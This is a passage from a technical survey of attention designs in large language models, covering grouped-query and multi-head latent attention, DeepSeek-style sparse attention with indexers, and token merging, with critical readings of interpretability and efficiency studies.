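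Researchers often avoid the problem by intervening on head outputs. A layer's output is exactly the sum of its heads' contributions, as *PeekKV* (2026) notes, so researchers can replace one contribution without changing the others. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches head outputs for this reason. But output patching doesn't show whether a head's effect depends on its query, its keys or its values.

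When query heads share keys, changing those keys affects every head in the group. A researcher can isolate one head by giving it a private copy of the altered keys. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, which studies Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text. Four query heads share each set of keys in this model, so the researchers recalculated the scores for the chosen head and left the other three unchanged. Each image showed a row of panels containing a shape and a letter, and the model had to name the letter inside a given shape. The researchers then gave eight selected heads keys from an image with a different arrangement. In 83.1% of cases, the model chose the panel where the shape appeared in that other image. It still read the letter from the original image, which suggests that these keys help to locate the panel rather than supply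 its letter.

Giving one head a private copy of the cache isolates that head, but it creates a state that can't occur in normal use, where all four heads read the same cache. Patching a single head can also miss an effect that appears when the whole group is patched, as *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how models solve small logic problems, found in Mistral-7B. This could happen if several heads use the same key for similar purposes, so that the unpatched heads preserve the original answer.

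Because heads can share keys and values, reports of ablations need to specify what the researchers removed. In *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), a study of compressed caches, knocking out one set of keys and values replaces the outputs of four heads in one design and all 16 in another, where the heads share a single set.

### Circuits in MHA and GQA models

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) argues that GQA makes models easier to analyze because there are fewer keys and values to examine. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, makes the stronger claim that GQA concentrates circuits in fewer heads. He compared Pythia models, which use MHA, with Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA, and counted how many ablations it took to destroy 80% of their performance on three tasks: working out who received an object in a sentence with two names, continuing a repeated sequence of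 random tokens, and recalling facts.

| Model | Attention | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | MHA | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | MHA | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GQA | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GQA | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The counts may not measure the same thing. Venkatesh explains the result by saying that ablating one key and value head disrupts every query head that shares it, which would be six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in Qwen2.5-7B. Six ablations could then affect up to 36 and 42 query heads respectively, more than the 22 and 28 in the Pythia models.

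In both Qwen models, the most important head for names and for facts is in the first layer. Disabling half of that layer's heads, or a quarter in the larger model, might damage the model's processing of any text, even though ablating heads in other layers did little harm. The paper is also inconsistent about what it removed. Its text attributes the 97.2% loss of factual accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B to removing one key and value head, but a table attributes it to removing the entire first layer. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and that isolating the effect of GQA would take matched models trained with and without it.

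*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on how many heads need distant text. The researchers gave each set of keys and values an adjustable gate that mixes ordinary attention with attention to only the first and most recent tokens. They trained the gates to keep the model's final activations close to the original's while it recalled passkeys from a long text, and penalized the use of ordinary attention. Sets whose gates kept a high share of ordinary attention belong to retrieval heads. On a test of finding one fact in a long text, a Llama 2 model with MHA matched its original accuracy when only 25% of its heads used ordinary attention. A Llama 3 model with GQA needed it in 50% of its key and value sets.

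Grouping alone could produce this difference, because a group must keep the full cache if any of its heads needs it. If 25% of heads were retrieval heads, scattered at random among groups of four, about 68% of the groups (1 − 0.75⁴) would contain at least one. Individual heads could therefore have much the same roles in both models, despite the higher figure for Llama 3.

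## Multi-head latent attention

In a GQA layer, heads in the same group share keys and values. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) gives every head its own keys and values again, yet usually needs a smaller cache than GQA. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. That model cost about one yuan per million tokens, roughly a hundredth of what competitors charged. Su (2024), in *The ultimate tug-of-war between cache and capacity*, cites MLA as one of the key technologies behind the price. DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and LongCat-Flash also use MLA, as do some of the layers in Kimi K3.

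### One small vector for all heads

An MLA layer computes its keys and values from a compressed copy of the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the steps, which for the token at position j and head u amount to

c_j = W_D x_j

k^u_j = W_UK^u c_j

v^u_j = W_UV^u c_j.

W_D shrinks the stream from 7,168 numbers to 512, producing the latent vector c_j. Each head has its own two matrices, W_UK and W_UV, which turn c_j into a key and a value of 128 numbers each. The cache stores c_j instead of the keys and values, because the model can rebuild them from c_j.

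It also stores a second key of 64 numbers, which carries the rotary encoding and which all the heads share. The total is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token and layer. MHA with 128 heads needs 32,768, and *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts the reduction at 57-fold. In the earlier example, with 61 layers and 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 9.2 gigabytes, compared with 33 for GQA with eight groups and 4.1 for MQA.

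DeepSeek-V3 compresses its queries in a similar way, but only to save memory during training. The formulas here omit query compression and a step that normalizes c_j.

The compression limits what a layer can read from earlier tokens. *Tucker Attention* (2026) compares designs by stacking the combined query and key matrices of all heads and finding the rank each design allows. For keys, GQA with eight groups allows 8 × 128 = 1,024 dimensions of the stream, while MLA allows 512, plus 64 for the small rotary key. An MLA layer therefore reads less of the stream than this GQA layer, but each MLA head can read its own mixture of the 512 dimensions, while a GQA head can read only the 128 its group shares.

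### Reading the latent vector without rebuilding keys

Rebuilding 128 keys and 128 values for every earlier token at every step would waste most of the time saved on reading the cache. The model can avoid it by changing the order of multiplication:

q · (W_UK c) = (W_UK^T q) · c.

Take a head with q = (1, 2), a token with c = (2, 1), and a W_UK whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 3). The rebuilt key is (3, 3), and its dot product with the query is 9. Multiplying the query by W_UK^T instead gives (1, 7), whose dot product with c is also 9. The software needs to do this only once per head for the new token, and can then use the resulting query with every token in the cache. Engineers call this matrix absorption.

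The same trick works for values. The weighted sum Σ_j a_ij W_UV c_j equals W_UV Σ_j a_ij c_j, so a head can sum the latent vectors first and expand the total once. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) notes that W_UV can then be merged with the output matrix W_O.

During generation, MLA is therefore a form of MQA. All heads read the same cached vector, using all 576 numbers as the key and the 512 outside the rotary part as the value. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes decoding this way. During training and while reading a prompt, when many queries need the same keys at once, the model usually rebuilds the keys and runs as ordinary MHA.

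Absorption uses the same algebra as the QK and OV circuits. Without the rotary key, head u's QK circuit is (W_Q^u)^T W_UK^u W_D and its OV circuit is W_O^u W_UV^u W_D. Researchers can compute both from the weights, as in a plain head, but W_D is a factor in the circuits of all 128 heads. Intervening on one cached c_j therefore changes the content keys and values of every head in the layer. To intervene on only one head, a researcher would have to give it its own copy of c_j, as with shared keys in GQA.

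Absorption requires more arithmetic. Each head multiplies 576 numbers per token for the score and 512 for the weighted sum, instead of 128 for each. Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *NVFP4-MLA* that this is 4.25 times the arithmetic of GQA with eight groups, and about 15 times as much per byte read. For the example model on an H100, reading the cache takes 2.7 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes at least 2.3, so memory bandwidth and computing power are both heavily used. On Nvidia's H20, which has faster memory but much less computing power, reading the cache takes 1.9 milliseconds and the arithmetic at least 15.

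### Why RoPE needs a key of its own

Suppose the model applied RoPE to the rebuilt keys, as it would in MHA. The dot product at distance m would become

q^T R(−m) W_UK c,

with a rotation between the query and W_UK. The query can still absorb the matrix, but the folded query is now W_UK^T R(m) q, which changes with the distance. In the small example, (1, 7) is correct at distance zero. At a distance where the pair has made a quarter turn, the folded query has to be (−2, 1), and the score drops from 9 to −3. For a text of 131,072 tokens, each head would need up to 131,072 folded queries, or else the software would have to rebuild and rotate all the keys.

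DeepSeek's solution is to keep rotation away from the latent vector. Each token gets one extra key straight from the residual stream, kR_j = R(j) W_KR x_j, and each head gets an extra query, qR^u_i = R(i) W_QR^u x_i. The score is the sum of two dot products:

s^u_ij = (q^u_i · k^u_j + qR^u_i · kR_j) / √(128 + 64).

The first can use absorption. The second needs none, because all heads share kR_j and the software can rotate it once before storing it. A head's full QK circuit at distance m is then

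G^u(m) = (W_Q^u)^T W_UK^u W_D + (W_QR^u)^T R(−m) W_KR.

The first term is the same at every distance, like the contribution of the unrotated pairs in RoPE-ID.

Heads that share one rotary key can still prefer different distances. If the shared key has a constant part, each head can turn its own rotary query by a different amount, so its score peaks at a different distance.

But the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the first term handles only content and the second only position. The matrix W_KR can copy information about the token's meaning into the rotary key, and W_D computes c_j from a stream that may already contain position information from earlier layers.

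Other designs avoid the separate key. Rotating c_j itself before storing it would also rotate the values, which DeepSeek-V4 has to correct in its output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need*, instead build each head's key as a weighted mixture of a few shared vectors, each as long as a normal key. Rotating the shared vectors rotates every mixture of them, so RoPE works on the whole key. With two shared vectors for keys and two for values, a 128-head layer would store 1,024 numbers per token. Zhang and colleagues report that their design matches or beats MLA, but it did somewhat worse in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

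The separate key also starts out on a larger scale than the rebuilt keys. In an untrained model, each coordinate of the separate key is a sum over all 7,168 numbers in the stream, while each coordinate of a rebuilt key is a sum over 512 latent numbers of similar size, so the separate key's coordinates have about 14 times the variance. Liu and colleagues correct this by multiplying the latent vector by a constant, which is √14 (about 3.7) for these sizes. They found that such scaling lowered the perplexity of their MLA model.

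### Quality compared with MHA and GQA

In DeepSeek's own tests for V2, GQA scored below MHA, while MLA matched or slightly beat MHA. But *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) points out that DeepSeek never compared MLA directly with GQA.

Liu and colleagues trained models with 2.9 billion parameters on 98 billion tokens of educational web text and adjusted the MLPs so that all the models were the same size. The table gives averages over seven collections of text and seven common-sense tasks.

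| Design | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MHA | 13.86 | 57.8% |
| MQA | 14.31 | 57.6% |
| GQA | 14.14 | 57.9% |
| MLA | 13.73 | 58.8% |

MLA outperforms MHA here even though its keys and values pass through a bottleneck. But part of its lead over GQA depends on the rest of the design. Adding a learned gate to each head's output improved GQA to 13.81 and MLA to 13.64, cutting the gap from 0.41 to 0.17. These models are also far below the size at which some engineers expect MLA to be worthwhile.

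*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, found that MLA performed worse than GQA when trained with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the update to each weight matrix across directions. The developers fixed most of the shortfall by splitting the query, key and value matrices into one piece per head before Muon evened out the updates, so that different heads could change at different rates.

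| Version | Cached numbers per token and layer | Reading (RACE) | Reasoning (BBH) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, 8 groups | 2,048 | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| MLA | 576 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA, updates split by head | 576 | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| Same, with fewer and wider heads | 576 | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

The report concludes that the repaired MLA matches GQA. The results are close, but GQA still leads on three of the four tests, using a cache 3.6 times as large as MLA's. The comparison also supports the complaint that MLA takes more tuning.

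The change in the last row reduces the arithmetic per generated token without changing the number of parameters or the amount of training computation. The developers widened each head from 192 to 256 numbers and removed a third of the heads. During generation, a folded query and the rotary part together have 576 numbers whatever the original size of the head, so having fewer heads reduces the arithmetic.

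### Turning GQA models into MLA models

Meng and colleagues proved that, with the same cache size, MLA can represent any GQA layer but GQA can't represent every MLA layer. Their proof leaves out RoPE. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) spells out the construction. The latent vector is the keys and values of all the groups joined together, and each head's W_UK and W_UV select its group's keys and values. Heads in the same group have identical matrices, which GQA requires but MLA doesn't.

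They converted Qwen2.5 models in a similar way, without shrinking the cache, and fine-tuned only the key and value matrices on an instruction dataset. The conversion added about 0.1 billion parameters to the 7-billion-parameter model. The converted models reached a lower training loss than the originals and did better on mathematics and programming.

Meng and colleagues credit MLA's greater expressive power for the benefit, but their control experiment suggests that it comes more from where training starts. A version that started from the simple picking-out matrices had the same extra parameters, and it scored 82.11% after training on GSM8K, against 81.96% for GQA. The larger gains appeared only when the matrices came from a singular value decomposition (a standard way to factor a matrix into orthogonal directions), even though both starting points allow the same set of functions.

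Shrinking the cache is harder because the original keys contain RoPE. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, use a procedure with three main steps:

1. They merge the groups' keys and values into one vector, as above.
2. They change the basis of the keys so that most of the positional information ends up in 64 coordinates, mixing only coordinates with similar rotation speeds. Those 64 become the separate rotary key.
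3. They rescale the remaining key coordinates and the values to similar sizes, then keep the 512 directions that preserve both best on sample texts.

The result is a new architecture, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating it as mere compression of a finished cache. The drop in accuracy before retraining supports this. Accuracy in the table is averaged over eight tasks.

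| Model | Cached numbers per token and layer | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 2,048 | 6.14 | 69.0% |
| Converted | 576 | 18.57 | 56.9% |
| Converted, then trained on 30 billion tokens | 576 | 7.06 | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 1,024 | 6.85 | 70.4% |
| Converted | 576 | 8.25 | 67.2% |
| Converted, then trained on 1 billion tokens | 576 | 7.29 | 70.6% |

Llama's average score recovers completely, but only because gains on other tasks offset a drop on the MMLU exam from 62.1% to 57.6%. Both models also got about 47 million tokens of instruction training at the end that the originals didn't get, so some of the recovery may be new learning that would have helped any version.

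### Variants for several processors

When operators split a model's attention heads across several processors, each processor must store MLA's whole latent vector, because every head uses all of it. In the example model split over eight processors, each would store 576 numbers per token and layer with MLA but only 256 with GQA. Operators can instead give each processor different texts, but then every processor needs its own copy of the attention weights, and some processors get longer texts than others.

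Zadouri and colleagues had earlier cut the latent vector in two and assigned each half to half of the heads. Liu and colleagues cut it into four blocks that every head still uses. In ordinary MLA, a head's key is the sum of what it rebuilds from the four blocks, and softmax comes after the sum:

output = softmax(q · Σ_b W_UK,b c_b + rotary part) applied to Σ_b W_UV,b c_b.

In their multi-head low-rank attention, softmax comes first:

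output = Σ_b [softmax(q · W_UK,b c_b + rotary part) applied to W_UV,b c_b].

Each of four processors can now handle one block of 128 latent numbers, along with the 64 numbers of the rotary key, and the model adds up the results. This design computes a different function from MLA, so it needs training from scratch. The 2.9-billion-parameter version had a perplexity of 13.67 and an accuracy of 58.8%, almost the same as MLA's. Its attention calculation ran about 2.8 times as fast as MLA's on texts of 131,072 tokens or more. Each head has four attention patterns instead of one, which would complicate any study that labels heads by where they attend.

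Group-query latent attention, from Meng and Pan, lets the same weights run in whichever of two ways suits the chip. It keeps the latent vector but makes the heads in a group share W_UK and W_UV. The model can then run with absorption, as in MLA, or by caching the groups' keys and values, as in GQA. The outputs are the same except for rounding. On a single H100-class chip, absorption is faster because it reads less data. On H20 chips, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, the GQA form is faster. With eight processors, the GQA form also needs less memory on each, storing 320 numbers per token per layer compared with 576 for absorption.

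The sharing raises training loss only slightly. With eight heads per group, the final training loss was 0.018 higher than MLA's in the smallest model and 0.004 higher in the largest. Meng and Pan didn't test these models on new text or on tasks.

### What a small model stores in its latent vector

Most research on MLA concerns speed. S, Sojitra and Chauhan describe *Through the Bottleneck* (July 2026) as the first study of MLA's internal mechanisms. They trained a model with 114 million parameters, 24 layers and eight heads per layer on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. The model's residual stream has 512 dimensions and its latent vector has 128. According to the paper's equations, each head has its own rotary key, whereas DeepSeek's heads share one.

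S and colleagues first asked how much of the latent vector the model uses. For W_D in each layer, they counted the singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. This effective rank averaged 58.8 out of 128, ranging from 44 in layer 6 to 88 in layer 15. A random matrix of the same shape would need about 124, so the low average does reflect training. They conclude that the bottleneck is larger than necessary and suggest that smaller latent vectors in some layers could save another 30% of the cache.

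They didn't test that. The count weighs all directions in the residual stream equally, although activations are much larger in some directions than in others, and W_UK or W_UV can amplify a direction that W_D shrinks. Deleting the weakest directions and measuring the loss would test it.

All five induction heads that S and colleagues detected are in layer 12, while previous-token heads appear mostly in earlier layers. They suspect that the shared latent vector causes induction heads to cluster, since a layer with the right information in c_j can supply it to all its heads. They contrast this with ordinary transformers, where Olsson and colleagues found induction heads spread over several layers. But they trained only one MLA model and no matching MHA model, so the clustering could come from the data, the model's size or the random seed.

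The detection is also weak. The scores range from 0.19 to 0.25 on 50 story passages of 64 tokens, whereas the strongest induction heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.98 on repeated random tokens. S and colleagues measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate any of them.

The third experiment used linear probes on 12,800 tokens, comparing the latent vector with the full stream. These are the results for layer 12.

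| Property | Latent vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token a character in the story? | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 bins | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The numbers don't support S and colleagues' interpretation of this as a "content-only representation" that discards position. Guessing would find the right bin 6.25% of the time, so 21.7% is over three times chance. The latent vector keeps about half of the stream's advantage over guessing, and an even smaller share of its accuracy on the next token, which isn't positional information. Any projection from 512 numbers to 128 would lose some information, so without a random projection for comparison, we can't tell whether training removed position in particular.

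The perfect result for characters may not mean much either. Most words in a story aren't characters, so a probe that always predicted "no" could score well, and the paper doesn't report what share of words are characters. The result hardly varies between layers, which would fit that explanation.

If the heads in layer 12 perform induction in the usual way, the key at each token must encode the identity of the previous token. That information could reach the key through c_j, which would then hold content from a neighboring position as well as its own. A probe for the previous token would have tested this directly.

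In the last experiment, S and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of three early tokens, measured how much c changed in each layer, and multiplied the change by the drop in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 15 scored highest, and they call it a "semantic hub" because it also has the highest effective rank. The drop in probability is the same for all layers in a run, so it can make some runs count more than others but can't show which layer's latent vector caused the drop. S and colleagues say that the measure is correlational and that they would need to restore the clean latent vectors, one layer at a time, to show a cause. Layer 7 is also evidence against a simple link between score and effective rank, because it has the second-highest effective rank reported (85) and the lowest score.

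### Clues from large models

DeepSeek-V3 is more than 5,800 times as large as that model, and researchers still know little about what its latent vectors contain. Two engineering studies have intervened on MLA in very large models.

Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, with 671 billion parameters, to their grouped design without retraining. Before the conversion, 16 heads could together read all 512 dimensions of the latent vector. Afterward, their keys and values could each read only 128. Average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 77.84% to 77.79%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 3.21 to 6.05. Heads in a large MLA model therefore overlap enough that the model can still answer multiple-choice questions when they read far fewer dimensions. Predicting ordinary text evidently requires more, though the low original perplexity might partly reflect memorized articles.

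Ni and colleagues at Nvidia studied the other part of the cache, the 64-number key. In the first few MLA layers of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, the largest values in this key were between 3.9 and 125 times the largest in the latent vector. Storing the whole cache in a four-bit format and calculating attention in that format lowered average scores on nine benchmarks. Adding a correction for the key alone restored them.

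| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.80 | 54.09 | 59.82 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.27 | 63.79 | 80.28 |

Without the correction, Kimi K3's score on the programming test SciCode fell from 58.5 to 2.3, while its score on the long-context test RULER fell only from 97.0 to 96.0. These 64 numbers clearly affect the model's output. But the four-bit format distorted them far more than it distorted the latent vector, so the experiment doesn't show that equally large errors would do more harm in these numbers than in the latent vector.

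Position can't fully explain the large values, because Kimi K3 keeps the separate key but doesn't rotate it. An explanation based on position would fit Jonasson's finding that unusually long vectors in DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rotary keys sit mostly in slow pairs. The difference in starting variance would apply with or without rotation, but a factor of 14 in variance is less than a factor of four in size, far short of 125. It's still unclear what Kimi K3 stores in this key, which DeepSeek designed for position.

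## Attention to selected or merged tokens

MLA shrinks the cache, but each head still compares a new token's query with an entry for every earlier token. After a million tokens, each head makes a million comparisons to generate the next token, and processing the whole text takes about 500 billion comparisons per head. Many recent models reduce this computation by attending to fewer entries, either by skipping most earlier tokens, merging several tokens into one entry, or doing both.

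Sliding-window attention, which reads only the last w tokens, is the simplest version. Its computation per token stops growing once the text is longer than w. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, because tokens inside the window have read their own windows in the layer below. Through L layers, it could travel up to about L × w tokens, but little of it seems to come that far. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that combines windows with attention to the whole text. DeepSeek rebuilt the model's lost window caches by rerunning only the last w tokens instead of the last L × w, with negligible loss of quality.

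Windowed attention alone is poor at retrieving distant facts. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) trained half-billion-parameter models in which every fourth layer was an attention layer and the rest were recurrent. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, the model with 2,560-token windows scored 3.0, compared with 34.7 for full attention.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

A model can also select which tokens each query reads. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which does this with a small extra component called an indexer. For the query at position i, a layer takes four steps.

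1. It computes a short indexer key g_j from the stream at each earlier position j. From the stream at position i, it computes several indexer queries p^u_i, one per indexer head u, and a weight w^u_i for each.
2. It gives every earlier token an index score, I_ij = Σ_u w^u_i · max(0, p^u_i · g_j).
3. It keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores.
4. All the ordinary heads run MLA on those tokens only, so softmax divides each head's attention among them.

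This example has two indexer heads, each with a weight of 1, and keeps two tokens.

| Token | Dot product, indexer head 1 | Dot product, indexer head 2 | Index score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 3 | −4 | 3 | yes |
| Lind | −1 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| often | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| sang | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

DeepSeek chose the cutoff at zero for speed, but it also affects which tokens are selected. Without the cutoff, the mismatch in head 2 would lower the score of "Vera" to −1, and "often" would take its place.

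DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model. It first froze everything else and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the model's attention. The target for each query was the sum of all the heads' attention weights, rescaled to add up to one. DeepSeek then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. It still trained the indexer only to imitate the attention, and the rest of the model only to predict the next token.

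In a layer with 128 heads, an indexer that perfectly imitated the heads' summed attention would always keep a token that gets more than 6.25% of one head's attention, even if the other heads ignore it. Such a token has more than 1/2,048 of the total, so fewer than 2,048 tokens can rank above it. The indexer could still lose attention that a head spreads thinly over thousands of tokens. Real indexers are also imperfect, and in the second stage the target covers only the selected tokens, so the indexer isn't directly corrected when it leaves out a token that a head would have used.

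The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor on short and long texts, and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. Its additional training could hide a small drop in performance from attending only to selected tokens.

Selection limits the computation in the ordinary heads, but the indexer still scores every earlier token. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how long each part takes in one layer during generation.

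| Context length | Indexer | Attention to selected tokens | Indexer's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.034 ms | 0.097 ms | 26% |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.154 ms | 0.100 ms | 61% |
| About 1 million tokens | 0.930 ms | 0.102 ms | 90% |

### Merged entries in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* merges tokens first, so the indexer has fewer entries to score. After the first two layers, the model alternates between two kinds of attention. The numbers here are for V4-Pro, the larger version, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

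Compressed sparse attention works as follows.

1. It merges every block of four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. Each token supplies two vectors, c_j for the entry of its own block and c'_j for the entry of the next block, so an entry draws on eight tokens.
2. An indexer with 64 heads scores the entries, using indexer keys merged in the same way, and keeps the top 1,024.
3. The layer adds unmerged entries for the last 128 tokens. A query may read only finished blocks before its own, because a later block could leak future text. Without this window, it would miss its closest neighbors.
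4. All 128 heads attend to the selected entries and the window together, using each entry as both key and value.

The entry for block b is

e_b = Σ_{j in b} α_j ⊙ c_j + Σ_{j in b−1} α'_j ⊙ c'_j,

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each coordinate has its own eight merging weights, which add up to one. The layer computes them with a softmax over scores that depend on each token's content and its place in the block.

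For example, suppose two tokens have the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 8). If their merging weights are 0.75 and 0.25 for the first coordinate and 0.5 each for the second, the merged entry is (3, 4). The weights don't depend on the query, so the merged entry is the same for every head and every later token.

Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens into each entry, without overlap between blocks. It has no indexer, and the heads attend to all the entries along with the same 128-token window, which gives them a coarse view of the whole text. The table compares the designs for a text of 1,048,576 tokens.

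| Layer | Entries for the whole text | Entries the indexer scores | Entries each head reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 2,048 |
| V4-Pro, compressed sparse | 262,144 | 262,144 | 1,024, plus window |
| V4-Pro, heavily compressed | 8,192 | none | 8,192, plus window |

DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. Most of the memory saving comes from merging, though lower numerical precision also helps. Leaving out indexer keys and windows, V4-Pro stores about 66 numbers per token, averaged over its two kinds of layer, compared with 576 for MLA. The smaller V4-Flash outperformed V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests of the base models, including long-context ones, but the training data and optimizer also changed, so these results don't show how much merging reduces quality.

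V4 also changes softmax. Each head has a learned number z, and its attention weights are

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(z) + Σ_k exp(s_ik)).

The weights can therefore add up to less than one, so a head with no good match can output almost nothing without an attention sink.

DeepSeek simplified the design in V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, by dropping heavily compressed attention and the overlap between merged entries. Some layers reuse an earlier layer's entries but make their own selection from them, while others reuse the selection too. In the upper half of the model, one indexer scores the whole text and picks a pool of candidates, for example 16,384 positions, and later indexers search only that pool. Computation per generated token grows by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

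### Searching groups of similar tokens

Merging every four tokens into one divides the indexer's computation by four, but the computation still grows with the length of the text. Two designs from late 2026 group tokens by content, so the indexer can score one average key per group.

*LongCat Recall Sparse Attention* (Zhang, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) searches in two stages. It divides the text into stretches of 1,024 tokens and sorts the tokens in each stretch into groups of eight whose indexer keys point in similar directions. Eight groups make a page. The indexer scores the average key of each group, ranks each page by its best group and keeps the top pages. It then scores individual tokens on those pages, together with the first 64 tokens, the latest 512 and any not yet grouped, and selects 2,048 in the usual way.

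Ranking a page by its best group matters because a page can contain one relevant group and seven irrelevant ones. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the attention captured by a full search the shortcut retained, excluding the first and latest tokens. Ranking pages by the average of their groups lowered this share by 1.1 percentage points at 64,000 tokens and 4.2 at a million.

At a million tokens, the two-stage search selected tokens 4.7 times as fast as DeepSeek's indexer, and the whole model ran almost twice as fast. Qwen3-4B averaged 45.04 on ten tasks with the two-stage search, 45.11 with DeepSeek's selection and 45.19 with full attention. A second model's scores were equally close. But the tasks, which include answering questions about stories and research papers, use texts far shorter than a million tokens.

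In Latent Sparse Attention, the indexer scores buckets of tokens rather than individual tokens. Kubicek and colleagues sum the indexer keys of every four neighboring tokens and cluster the sums into buckets of about eight tokens. Each query scores the buckets' centers and takes tokens from the highest-scoring buckets until it has 2,048 or 4,096. It attends to these tokens, the first four tokens and the latest 512. Kubicek and colleagues added this method to two already trained models by training only small projection matrices.

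One of the models tested was GLM-5.3-Flash, whose own indexer scores blocks of four tokens. At 10 million tokens, the new method made one attention layer 22.7 times as fast at reading a prompt and 4.6 times as fast at generating text. For the whole model, time to first token fell by a factor of 2.2 to 5.8 on H200 processors, depending on how the work was split among them. In long-context tests, the model with the new method scored within 3 points of the original up to a million tokens and fell up to 8 points behind between 2 and 5 million. A variant that arranges the buckets in a tree needs far fewer comparisons on very long texts, but scored 55.8 on RULER at 10 million tokens, compared with 66.8 for the plain version.

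The other model, Qwen-3.8-27B, normally uses full attention. With Latent Sparse Attention, it stayed within 5 points of its original scores up to a million tokens and beat them at 10 million, scoring 63.9 on RULER instead of 59.9. Reaching 10 million tokens required YaRN with an extension factor of 40. The indexer uses only the unrotated coordinates of queries and keys, so rotation doesn't directly affect which tokens it picks, which might explain the higher score. The difference is also small for a test with 20 prompts per task.

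Kubicek and colleagues also trained a version from scratch in the half-billion-parameter experiment. It scored 32.2 at 128,000 tokens, while the sliding-window model scored 3.0 despite reading about as many tokens per query. Which tokens the model reads matters much more in this experiment than how many it reads.

### What indexers select

Most research on indexers is about speed, and the evidence on what they learn is largely descriptive. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), an indexer selects blocks of tokens separately for each group of heads. Every group selected nearby tokens and the first block, which contains the attention sink, although the design didn't require the first block to be selected. The groups differed in which distant positions they added. *LISA* (2026) shows a similar mix of mostly recent tokens, plus punctuation and sinks, in two sample texts that it presents only as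 illustrations. An indexer that imitates ordinary attention should show the same pattern.

The selected tokens also stay fairly stable from step to step during generation. *SPIN* (2026) uses the index scores from earlier steps to predict which tokens will matter next and skips scoring many of the others.

Neighboring layers often need the same tokens, so *IndexCache* (2026) saves time by reusing one layer's selection in others. When Zan and colleagues copied a selection to the next layers without further training, quality dropped substantially. They fixed this by training the shared indexer to match the attention of all the layers it served. *LatentIndex* (2026) measures how much of each head's attention a selection captures, relative to the best 2,048 tokens for that head. Selecting tokens separately for each layer captured more than reusing one selection, so the layers don't need exactly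 the same tokens.

Researchers could analyze an indexer's weights much as they analyze an attention head's. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) points out that index scores and attention scores both come from low-rank products of the same layer input. If we ignore any rotation, each indexer head has its own QK circuit, because p^u_i · g_j = x_i^T (W_P^u)^T W_G x_j, where W_P^u and W_G produce its queries and keys. The indexer then applies a cutoff at zero and the weights w^u_i to these products to get the final score, so no single matrix describes the whole indexer.

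### Interpreting selected and merged attention

The consequences for interpretation are mostly deduced from the designs and haven't yet been tested in experiments. With an indexer, a head can attend only to the tokens the indexer selects, and the head's QK circuit describes only how it divides its attention among them. In "dogs often bark", the toy head gave "dogs" 89% of its attention. If an indexer dropped "dogs", the head would split its attention equally between "often" and "bark", even though its own weights hadn't changed.

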